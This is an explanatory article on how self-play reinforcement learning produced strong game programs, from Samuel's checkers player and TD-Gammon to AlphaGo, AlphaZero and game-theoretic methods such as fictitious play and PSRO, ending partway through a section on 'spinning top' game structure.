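# Self-play in games: why exact, cheap feedback produced superhuman players, and where the method stopped working

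## What self-play is and what a board game supplies

Self-play is a method of training a computer program by having it play a game against copies of itself and adjust its play according to who wins. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns from a score, without a teacher who supplies the correct action each time. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also count play against past versions of the program as self-play, and many systems keep old copies as opponents. The idea dates from the 1950s. It became widely known in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and partly from self-play, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi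 (Japanese chess) from self-play alone.

### The terms, in noughts and crosses

A program that plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is an agent, meaning it observes a situation (the marks on the board) and chooses an action (an empty square). Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A beginner's policy might give each of the nine squares on the empty board a probability of one ninth. A better policy gives a probability of one to a square that completes a row, whenever there is one.

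One game of tic-tac-toe, from the empty board to the finish, is an episode. The reward is the number the agent is trained to maximise: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and nothing before the end. The value of a position is the expected final result when play continues from there, and it depends on how both sides choose their moves. If both sides move at random, the player who starts wins about 58% of games and loses about 29%, so the empty board is worth roughly +0.3 to that player. If both sides play perfectly, every game is a draw, so the empty board is worth 0.

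A simulator is a program that applies the rules of a game. It takes a position and a move, and returns the next position, whether the game is over and, if so, who won. A simulator for noughts and crosses needs only a few dozen lines of code.

In self-play the same policy chooses the moves for both sides, the simulator plays them out, and the learner changes its estimates after each game or each move. The hard part is to work out which moves deserve the credit for a win that came several moves later. One widely used answer is temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each position a little towards the estimate for the position that followed it:

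V(A) ← V(A) + α [V(B) − V(A)]

Here V is the estimated value, B is the position that came after A, and α is a small step size, say 0.1. Suppose A has an estimate of 0 and B is a finished win, worth +1. The estimate for A rises to 0.1. When a later game passes through the position just before A, that position gains a tenth of A's 0.1. Over many games, the final results change the estimates of earlier and earlier positions, back towards the opening. The agent must also sometimes try moves that look second best, or it will never correct estimates that are too low.

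Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a table can hold an estimate for each. Plaat puts the number of positions at about 10^20 for backgammon, 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go, which is too many for any table. These games need a neural network instead, which is a formula with many adjustable weights that turns a position into an estimate. It gives similar estimates to similar positions, including ones it was not trained on.

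### Six properties

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who surrounds more of the board wins. Self-play relies on six properties that Go and chess share.

1. A programmer can copy the rules exactly, and a computer can then run them millions of times at very little cost.
2. Nobody disputes the final result, because the rules themselves settle what counts as checkmate or who holds more territory.
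3. There are two players with strictly opposed aims, so that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss (a zero-sum game) and neither has anything to gain from cooperation.
4. Nothing is hidden, since both players see the whole board and every move made so far.
5. Games are short enough, and the moves in each position few enough (about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, by Plaat's count), that even random play ends in some wins and losses.
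6. The test is the same game as the training, with the same board and the same rules, and only the opponent changes.

The fifth property matters because, with a reward only at the end, a beginner that never reached a win or a loss would receive the same reward after every episode and have nothing to learn from. Noughts and crosses avoids this problem because the board fills up after nine moves. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier position, which stops a game from looping.

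People who worked on game-playing programs recognized early how valuable the first two properties were. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959), an engineer at IBM, wrote that an activity suited to machine-learning experiments must have a definite goal and definite, known rules. Unfortunately, he added, "many problems of economic importance do not" meet the second requirement. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995), also of IBM, noted that a simulated game yields potentially unlimited experience, whereas a program that learns to trade in a financial market may have only a fixed stock of past prices.

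### An opponent of the right strength

A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster loses every game. Its good and bad moves all lead to −1, so it cannot tell them apart from the results. A player who always wins has the same problem. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits.

A copy of the learner is always its equal, even as the learner improves. In noughts and crosses, both sides might start by playing at random and completing rows by accident. The learner finds that completing a row wins. Its copy now completes rows too, so the learner starts to lose when it leaves two enemy marks in an open row, and it discovers blocking. Once the copy also blocks, a single threat no longer wins, so the learner has to make two at once. Each lesson becomes worth learning when the previous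 one stops winning games, so the lessons come in order without a teacher.

Plaat calls this a curriculum, a sequence of examples that runs from easy to hard, and says it is why AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, trained faster than the original AlphaGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the effect similarly but adds that a learner that plays only its current self may forget how to beat earlier versions, which is one reason to keep the old copies.

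A small experiment in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tests the claim directly. Patwa trained three programs to play a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. One program played against its current self, another against a mixture of its earlier selves, and the third only against a fixed, fairly strong program written by hand. Each trained for 320,000 games. Patwa then tested each program against three copies of the hand-written one, so an equally strong player would win 25% of the time. The program trained against its current self won 43.5% of these games, and the one trained against its earlier selves won 40.6%. The program trained only against the hand-written opponent won 37.8%, even though it faced the same opponent in the test. Patwa's explanation is that games against a fixed opponent keep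 reaching the same few kinds of position. Each setting had only one training run, so the gaps may be partly due to luck, although a different learning algorithm also did best with current self-play.

Self-play worked less well in older research on Go. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski found it "sluggish", because the network started out knowing nothing and never met a skilled player. A network that trained against Wally, a weak Go program, soon overtook one that trained against itself. After about 2,000 games, however, it had begun to specialise in beating Wally and was getting worse against another program. A competent fixed opponent can apparently help a network learn faster at first, but what it learns may not carry over to other opponents.

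### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had a learning program for checkers (draughts) running by 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in piece count and the freedom to move. It learned by changing the weights and swapping features in and out of the sum.

Samuel's first attempts to have one program learn while it played both sides did not go well, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's scoring to Beta. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program drastically changed Alpha's weights in case it was stuck. Over a first series of 28 games, the play improved from extremely poor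 to what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". He concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author within 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

After each move, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score it obtained by looking ahead from the current one, and changed its weights so that the two agreed better. These changes did not depend on who eventually won. Richard Sutton, who named temporal-difference learning, later called this its earliest and best-known use. Samuel saw that a program could make the scores agree perfectly by scoring something irrelevant, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes. To prevent this, he always kept the difference in pieces in the score and fixed its sign himself; with the opposite sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

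### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a track in opposite directions, and can send a lone enemy checker back to the start by landing on it. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) described a neural network that learned the game from the outcomes of games against itself. This work led to TD-Gammon, the first major success of self-play.

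The network took in a position and returned its estimate of the chances of each result. To move, the program scored every legal move and took the best one for the side whose turn it was. After each move it changed the network's weights w by the rule

change in w = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

Y[t] is the estimate at move t, and ∇Y[k] is the direction in which to shift the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction applies. At 0 it changes only the latest estimate, and at 1 it also applies fully to every earlier estimate in the game. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y[t+1], which ties the estimates to winning. Samuel had relied on the count of pieces for this.

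The network began with random weights, so it played at random. Its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people, but they did end. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from games by experts. Lecture slides by Kang put the figure at 300,000. To improve the network further, Tesauro added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and later a short look-ahead, so the versions that rivalled the best human players started with more than the bare rules. A web article, *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, gives 1.5 million training games for version 2.1.

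TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games of backgammon against three top players in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Because the game uses dice, forty games are too few to show which of two nearly equal players is better. Stronger evidence of the program's skill is that experts changed how they played. For some thirty years they had played certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting. When TD-Gammon played each candidate position out to the end thousands of times, a different move had better results, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

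### Why Go took two decades longer

Go has all six properties, but self-play made almost no progress on it at first. Schraudolph and colleagues applied TD-Gammon's method, with few changes, to Go on a small 9-by-9 board. The network needed 659,000 training games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak Go program.

In his 1995 article, Tesauro suggested several reasons why backgammon was unusually well suited to self-play. The dice lead to new positions, whereas in a game without chance, a program playing itself can circle within a small set of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works only against itself. The dice also mean that a small change in the position makes a small change in the chance of winning, while in chess or Go it may turn a win into a loss. Simple rules of thumb also work surprisingly well in backgammon. A formula that only adds up a fixed value for each checker on each point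 plays better than a typical human beginner. Go has no equally easy starting point, because the value of a stone depends on the stones around it.

Schraudolph and colleagues chose among moves at random to stand in for the dice, but the design of the network mattered more. They built it to treat a pattern of stones much the same anywhere on the board and with the colours reversed, and had it predict the fate of every point rather than only the final margin. With these changes, the network trained by self-play narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games, about 200 times fewer than before, though it still played weakly and on a small board. Plaat adds that the computers of the 1990s were too slow to train large networks, and that a 1996 Go program that learned in a similar way did no better than programs with hand-written rules. A game with all six properties can supply as much correct experience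 as anyone wants to generate, but the learner must also be able to use it.

Even a learner that can do so depends on the supply, and each of the six properties fails in some well-known game or task.

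## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero turned wins and losses into skill

Between 2015 and 2018, DeepMind built a series of programs for Go, and then for chess and shogi, games that have all six properties. The remaining difficulty was their size. In principle, a program can solve any such game by trying every move, every reply, and so on to the end. But a game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, so the full tree has roughly 10^360 positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

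A program can narrow this tree by using a good policy to try only the plausible moves. It can also make the tree shallower by stopping after a few moves and using a good estimate of value to judge who is ahead. AlphaGo learned its policy mainly from people and its value estimates from self-play, while its successors learned both from self-play.

### How AlphaGo learned

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began by teaching a 13-layer neural network to imitate strong human players. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server and trained the network to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen in each position. After three weeks on 50 graphics chips, the network's first choice matched the human's in 57% of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44% for the best earlier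 program.

The second stage was self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If z is the reward at the end of the game and p(a|s) is the probability of move a in position s, the weights ρ changed after each game by the rule

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

applied to every move the learner had made. A win made all of those moves more likely in future, and a loss made all of them less likely. This is crude, since a player can win in spite of several blunders. It works on average, because over many games a blunder turns up more often in losses than in wins. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 trial games before each move, although the network itself did not look ahead at all.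 An earlier network that had learned only from human moves had won 11%.

In the third stage, the team trained a second network to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on every position in human games. Consecutive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and used just one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This value network estimated the expected result when the self-play network plays both sides, which only approximates the result of perfect play.

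### Looking ahead with both networks

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since 2006. The search builds a small part of the game tree by looking ahead many times from the current position. Each look-ahead follows moves that have done well so far or that the policy gives a high probability, until it reaches a position new to the tree. The program evaluates that position and adds the result to a running average for every move that led there. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

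AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end, in which a much simpler policy chose each move for both sides in about two millionths of a second. Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The complete program, running on one machine, rated 2,890. It rated 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the quick games. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517.

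In 2016, AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the imitation network, which had learned from human games, than with those of the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated on a single best one. The value network, which judged positions, however, worked better when it was based on self-play.

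In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, though he won two of five faster, informal games. By the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, the team had enlarged the networks and moved the program to 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. They had also begun training the value network on games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself.

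### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would have played it. The engineers checked the program's estimate of the probability that a human would choose the move, which was about 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this estimate came from the imitation network. A program that only copied people would therefore almost never have played the move. AlphaGo played it because its look-aheads led to positions that scored well, and those scores came largely from self-play. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond and lost the game.

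Lee said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo and that he now thought it was creative. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents the move as the moment when AI methods looked ready for real scientific problems. Dean's view is closer to that of a DeepMind engineer who, in a documentary about the match, called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", in the sense that it combined existing methods at very large scale and with careful engineering. These views are compatible because a familiar method can find an unfamiliar move if its estimates of value do not come from people. AlphaGo's estimates also had gaps. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, and IT Brew (2025) reports that the team then searched for a bug and found none.

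### What AlphaGo Zero removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned without human games. The original AlphaGo's networks had received 48 numbers for each point on the board, including hand-designed inputs such as how many stones a move would capture or whether it would work in a ladder, a long chase across the board. AlphaGo Zero received only the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. It also stopped using quick games played to the end, and it replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network.

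The more important change was to make search part of training. AlphaGo had used search mainly to play better with networks that were already trained. AlphaGo Zero searched before every move in its training games, and its network learned to predict the moves the search selected.

For a position s, the network outputs a pair (p, v). The first part, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the final result for the player whose turn it is. The search keeps three quantities for each move a: the network's probability P(a), the number of times N(a) that the search has tried the move, and Q(a), the average value of the positions that those tries reached. Each look-ahead takes the move with the highest score

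Q(a) + C × P(a) × √(total tries of all moves) / (1 + N(a))

where C is a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network recommends and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. The same rule chooses the next move at each position further down the tree, from the point of view of whichever player is to move there.

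### A small search by hand

Suppose a player has only two legal moves. Move A captures a stone but allows a strong reply, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8. Move B strengthens a weak group and gets 0.2. The numbers are invented, the values are from the player's point of view, and C is 1. Both scores start at 0, so assume the search tries A first because it has the higher probability.

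| Look-ahead | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.57 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.41 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | A | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.41 | B | +0.3 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.39 | B | +0.3 |

The first look-ahead evaluates the position just after the capture at 0.2, which seems fine. The second goes one move further, to the opponent's strong reply, and gets −0.6. The average for A is now (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. Both tries so far have been of A, so before the third look-ahead its score is −0.2 + 0.8 × √2/3 = 0.18. B, which has not been tried, scores 0.2 × √2 = 0.28, so the search tries B next. It returns to A once, at the seventh look-ahead, because the bonus for A grows while A goes untried,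 but that try also goes badly.

After ten look-aheads, the search has tried A three times and B seven times. Dividing these counts by their total gives new probabilities, π = (0.3, 0.7), compared with the network's initial estimate of p = (0.8, 0.2). The search now ranks B above A without any new training, because the same network evaluates the position more accurately after the strong reply to A than before it.

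For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to these counts, so that its games would vary. After that, it chose the most-tried move. It also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, which gave every move some chance of being tried.

### Training on the search and the result

Suppose the program plays B and eventually wins. It stores the position with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result z = +1. A position where the opponent was to move gets z = −1. The network, whose weights are θ, then changes so as to reduce the loss

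l = (z − v)^2 − π log p + c‖θ‖^2

The middle term is the negative sum of π log p over all legal moves, and it is smallest when p equals π. In the example it contributes 1.19 to the loss at first and would contribute 0.61 if p became (0.3, 0.7). Training therefore moves p towards the move probabilities that the search found. The last term, scaled by a very small constant c, discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its games.

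The first term corrects the value. If the network had predicted v = +0.1 for this position, the win makes the error (1 − 0.1)^2 = 0.81, and training raises v. A loss would lower it. A single win is weak evidence, but if the program wins 65 of 100 games from similar positions and loses 35, the total error is smallest when v equals the average result, +0.3.

Both parts of the network are now a little better, so the next search starts from better guesses. It spends fewer tries on A and can look deeper into B. Its counts make a better target, and the games that follow give more accurate results. The final result of each game comes from the rules, which prevents the network from reinforcing its own mistakes, as it could if it learned only from search. Samuel's scores had this problem because they matched but did not measure anything useful. The result alone gives only one number for a whole game,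 which is all that AlphaGo's second stage learned from. The search adds a separate target for every move, so the program can learn that one move was bad in a game it won.

A network can learn a good deal of Go from searches and then play without searching, but most of AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength still depended on looking ahead. Silver and colleagues tested a larger version, trained for 40 days, with and without its search. It rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still finds it mysterious how a ten-layer network can stand in for such a deep search.

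### The simulator's two jobs

This training loop uses the exact rules of the game in two ways. As in any self-play, the simulator carries out the moves of each training game and determines the winner. It also works out the positions that would follow from possible moves during each search. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 look-aheads for each move, or about 240,000 in a game of 150 moves.

The second job demands more of the simulator. It has to start from any position, try a line of play, and return to the same position to try another. A person who trades shares or drives a car cannot take a decision back to see what else might have happened. The rules must also be right in positions far from ordinary play, since the search will happily go there. If the simulator allowed an illegal capture, the search would find it, count it as an excellent move, and pass it on to the network as a target. (A later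 program, MuZero, does without given rules in its search.)

### Did human games hold the program back?

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days. After three hours it played like a beginner, focusing on capturing stones, and after 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that were new to professionals. It learned ladders, one of the first things people learn, much later in training.

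After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At 72 hours the two played 100 games at the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won them all, using 4 TPUs while the older program used 48. AlphaGo Zero had trained without human games, but it also had a better network, so the match couldn't show how much each change contributed. Silver and colleagues separated these effects by training different network designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging policy and value into one network added about 600 more.

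Two other comparisons help show how much the human games mattered. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The second, closer comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and kept the hand-designed inputs. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. This shows that a program could become the strongest Go player of its time without human data. It does not prove that human data did harm, since the two programs also differed in other ways.

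### AlphaZero and the match with Stockfish

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts about Go. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so the program made eight training examples out of each one. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero, introduced by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, omitted this step and allowed for draws. It also dropped a test in which a new network had to win 55% of its games against the best one so far before it could generate training games, and instead kept updating one network. The team trained a separate copy for each of the three games (Go, chess and shogi) with nearly identical settings.

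DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, judged by games at one second per move. Generating those four hours' worth of games on a single TPU would have taken more than two years. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 25 of its wins it played white, which moves first. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

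Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand. Stockfish scored positions with a fast formula that people had designed and tuned. Its alpha-beta search skipped a line of play once another line proved it irrelevant. AlphaZero's network was far slower but picked out the lines worth examining. Silver and colleagues suggest a second reason AlphaZero could win while examining fewer positions. Alpha-beta search relies on the best reply it can find at each step, so one badly misjudged position can decide the choice of move. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, so some of the network's mistakes cancel out.

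Chess programmers objected that the match had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones, as it does in tournaments. It ran 64 parallel searches but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing the positions it had evaluated. At 70 million positions a second, a minute's search covers about four positions for every byte of that memory. The version of Stockfish was also a year old. And there is no obvious way to make the hardware equal when one program runs on ordinary processors and the other on chips built for neural networks.

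*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the work by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2018. It reported a new match of 1,000 games, played at tournament time limits of three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move, with 32 gigabytes of memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero was still the stronger player under fairer conditions.

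### What people still supplied

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge except the rules, but the team had to make some decisions about those rules. For Go, they had to choose scoring rules that give a definite result in any position, because human players often stop before every border is settled and agree on the rest. They also capped the length of games and counted chess and shogi games that exceeded the limit as draws.

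People designed the network as well. It treats the board as a grid, and its inputs for chess include the right to castle and the number of times a position has occurred. People also set the number of look-aheads, the size of the training steps and the amount of random noise, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero reused the search constants that an automatic procedure had tuned for AlphaGo Zero. None of these choices specified what a good move looks like, but it took experts to make them, and the experts could check them quickly and cheaply by running more games.

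### Chess and Go programs in 2026

Leela Chess Zero learns and searches much as AlphaZero did, so it fits the claim in ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) that AlphaZero is the program "on which all modern chess engines are based". Stockfish fits less well because it adopted only part of the idea. Since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, but it has kept its alpha-beta search. In Go, the leading open-source program, KataGo, trains by self-play with a search like AlphaGo Zero's. Its programmers have put back some hand-designed inputs, including whether a ladder works, because these reduce the computation needed for training.

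## Why beating a copy of yourself can be enough

AlphaZero never played a person or Stockfish in training, yet it beat Stockfish in a 100-game match. The mathematical reason to expect such a result comes from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 about games between two players with strictly opposed aims.

### The minimax theorem

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each move. If Ann always plays rock and Bob knows it, he plays paper and wins every round. If Ann picks each move at random with probability 1/3, Bob gains nothing by knowing her strategy. Whatever he plays, on average he wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, so his average score is 0.

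For any such game, suppose the first player chooses move i with probability p(i), the second chooses move j with probability q(j), and A(i, j) is the amount the first player then wins from the second. The first player's average winnings are

E(p, q) = Σ p(i) A(i, j) q(j), summed over all pairs of moves

and von Neumann proved that

max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v

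On the left, the first player announces a set of probabilities and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player announces first. Both sides equal the same number v, the value of the game, so announcing first is no disadvantage. The first player therefore has a strategy that guarantees an average of at least v, and the second has one that holds the first to an average of at most v, even if the opponent knows the strategy. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

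If the rules treat both players alike, the game's value v is 0. Chess and Go give one side the first move, but the players can alternate who moves first. Someone who plays an equilibrium strategy on both sides then cannot lose on average to anyone, including a world champion or a program built specially to beat them. The strategy depends only on the rules, so they need no model of the opponent, and a program might find the strategy without ever playing a human.

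The theorem also covers long games if each "move" in the table is a complete plan that gives a reply to every position. In chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, an equilibrium plan does not have to be random. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* that suitable self-play algorithms get as close to an equilibrium as desired, given enough games. They also found that learning the best reply to one particular opponent can be computationally harder than learning an equilibrium, so ignoring the human opponent may make the problem easier.

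The theorem guarantees at least an even score, but not a win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves equally only ties, on average, with someone who always plays rock, because no move is a mistake against an equal mix. Chess and Go have many moves that lose against correct play, and even champions make some of them. A superhuman program scores better than even because its opponents make these errors.

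### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would win, on average, against a fixed strategy. If a player uses p on one side of the game and q on the other, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it as

exploitability = ½ × [max over p′ of E(p′, q) − min over q′ of E(p, q′)]

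which is what a perfect opponent wins when playing each side half the time. It is zero only at an equilibrium.

If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock gains 0 and always playing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best reply, and its gain of 0.25 is the player's exploitability. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. The half-rock player still beats an opponent who always plays scissors, so results against a few opponents can hide a weakness.

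### Chasing cycles

Suppose a program starts by always playing rock and trains until it finds the best reply to itself, which is paper. The best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. The program's exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though each version beats the one before it in every round and a chart of those wins would look like steady progress.

Self-play of this kind assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This is true when each player has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result, but not when strategies beat one another in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between programs is the sum of a part that follows ratings and a cyclic part, in which each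 program's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part, while most games that people play have both.

### Replying to the average

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all past ones. In each round, the learner plays the best reply to the opponent's record so far. In the table below, two copies play rock-paper-scissors this way, starting with rock. They always choose the same move as each other. If two replies are equally good, they repeat their last move.

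| Moves added | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Next best reply | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 3 paper | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 6 scissors | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 9 rock | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 12 paper | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |

The moves still cycle, but each move's share of the record approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these shares always approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The approach is slow. In this example, it takes more than 6,000 rounds to reduce exploitability to 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

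Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is never slower than this in the long run. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that it is slower in a game with ten moves per player, even with no ties between best replies after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how slow it can get. In one of the paper's games, with 20 moves per player, a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

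A program learning Go cannot list its strategies in a table, so it needs a separate training run to find each best reply. An approximation that takes less computation is to keep old copies of the program and pick opponents from them at random, as AlphaGo did in its second stage of training.

### Growing a population

Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, including bad ones from early in training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that bases the weights on the results of games between policies. PSRO keeps a population of policies and plays them against one another to fill in a table of average results. It uses the table to compute a mixture of the policies, such as an equilibrium of the small game in which each player may only pick a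 policy from the population. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the population, and starts again.

In rock-paper-scissors, the population might begin with rock alone. The best reply is paper, so PSRO adds paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best reply to that is scissors. So far the new policies are the same as in naive self-play. But PSRO has kept rock, so it can compute the equilibrium among all three policies, which is to play each a third of the time. No reply gains anything against this mixture, so the method stops with an exploitability of zero.

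The method needed three policies here because the whole game has only three moves. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case it has to list every strategy in a game, which is infeasible for Go. It can work in a large game only if a small set of policies covers most of what matters. It also takes a lot of computing, and the measurements in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) show that most of this goes into playing the games that fill in the table.

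Training against a population of policies can be worthwhile in strongly cyclic games. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide a fixed army among several battlefields and the larger force wins each battlefield. Training against an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies did far better than self-play against the latest one. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of past and specialised opponents for similar reasons.

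### Real games as spinning tops

AlphaZero trained only against its current self, so if cycles were as common in Go as in rock-paper-scissors, it should have kept switching between strategies without improving. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation, proposing that the strategies of games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

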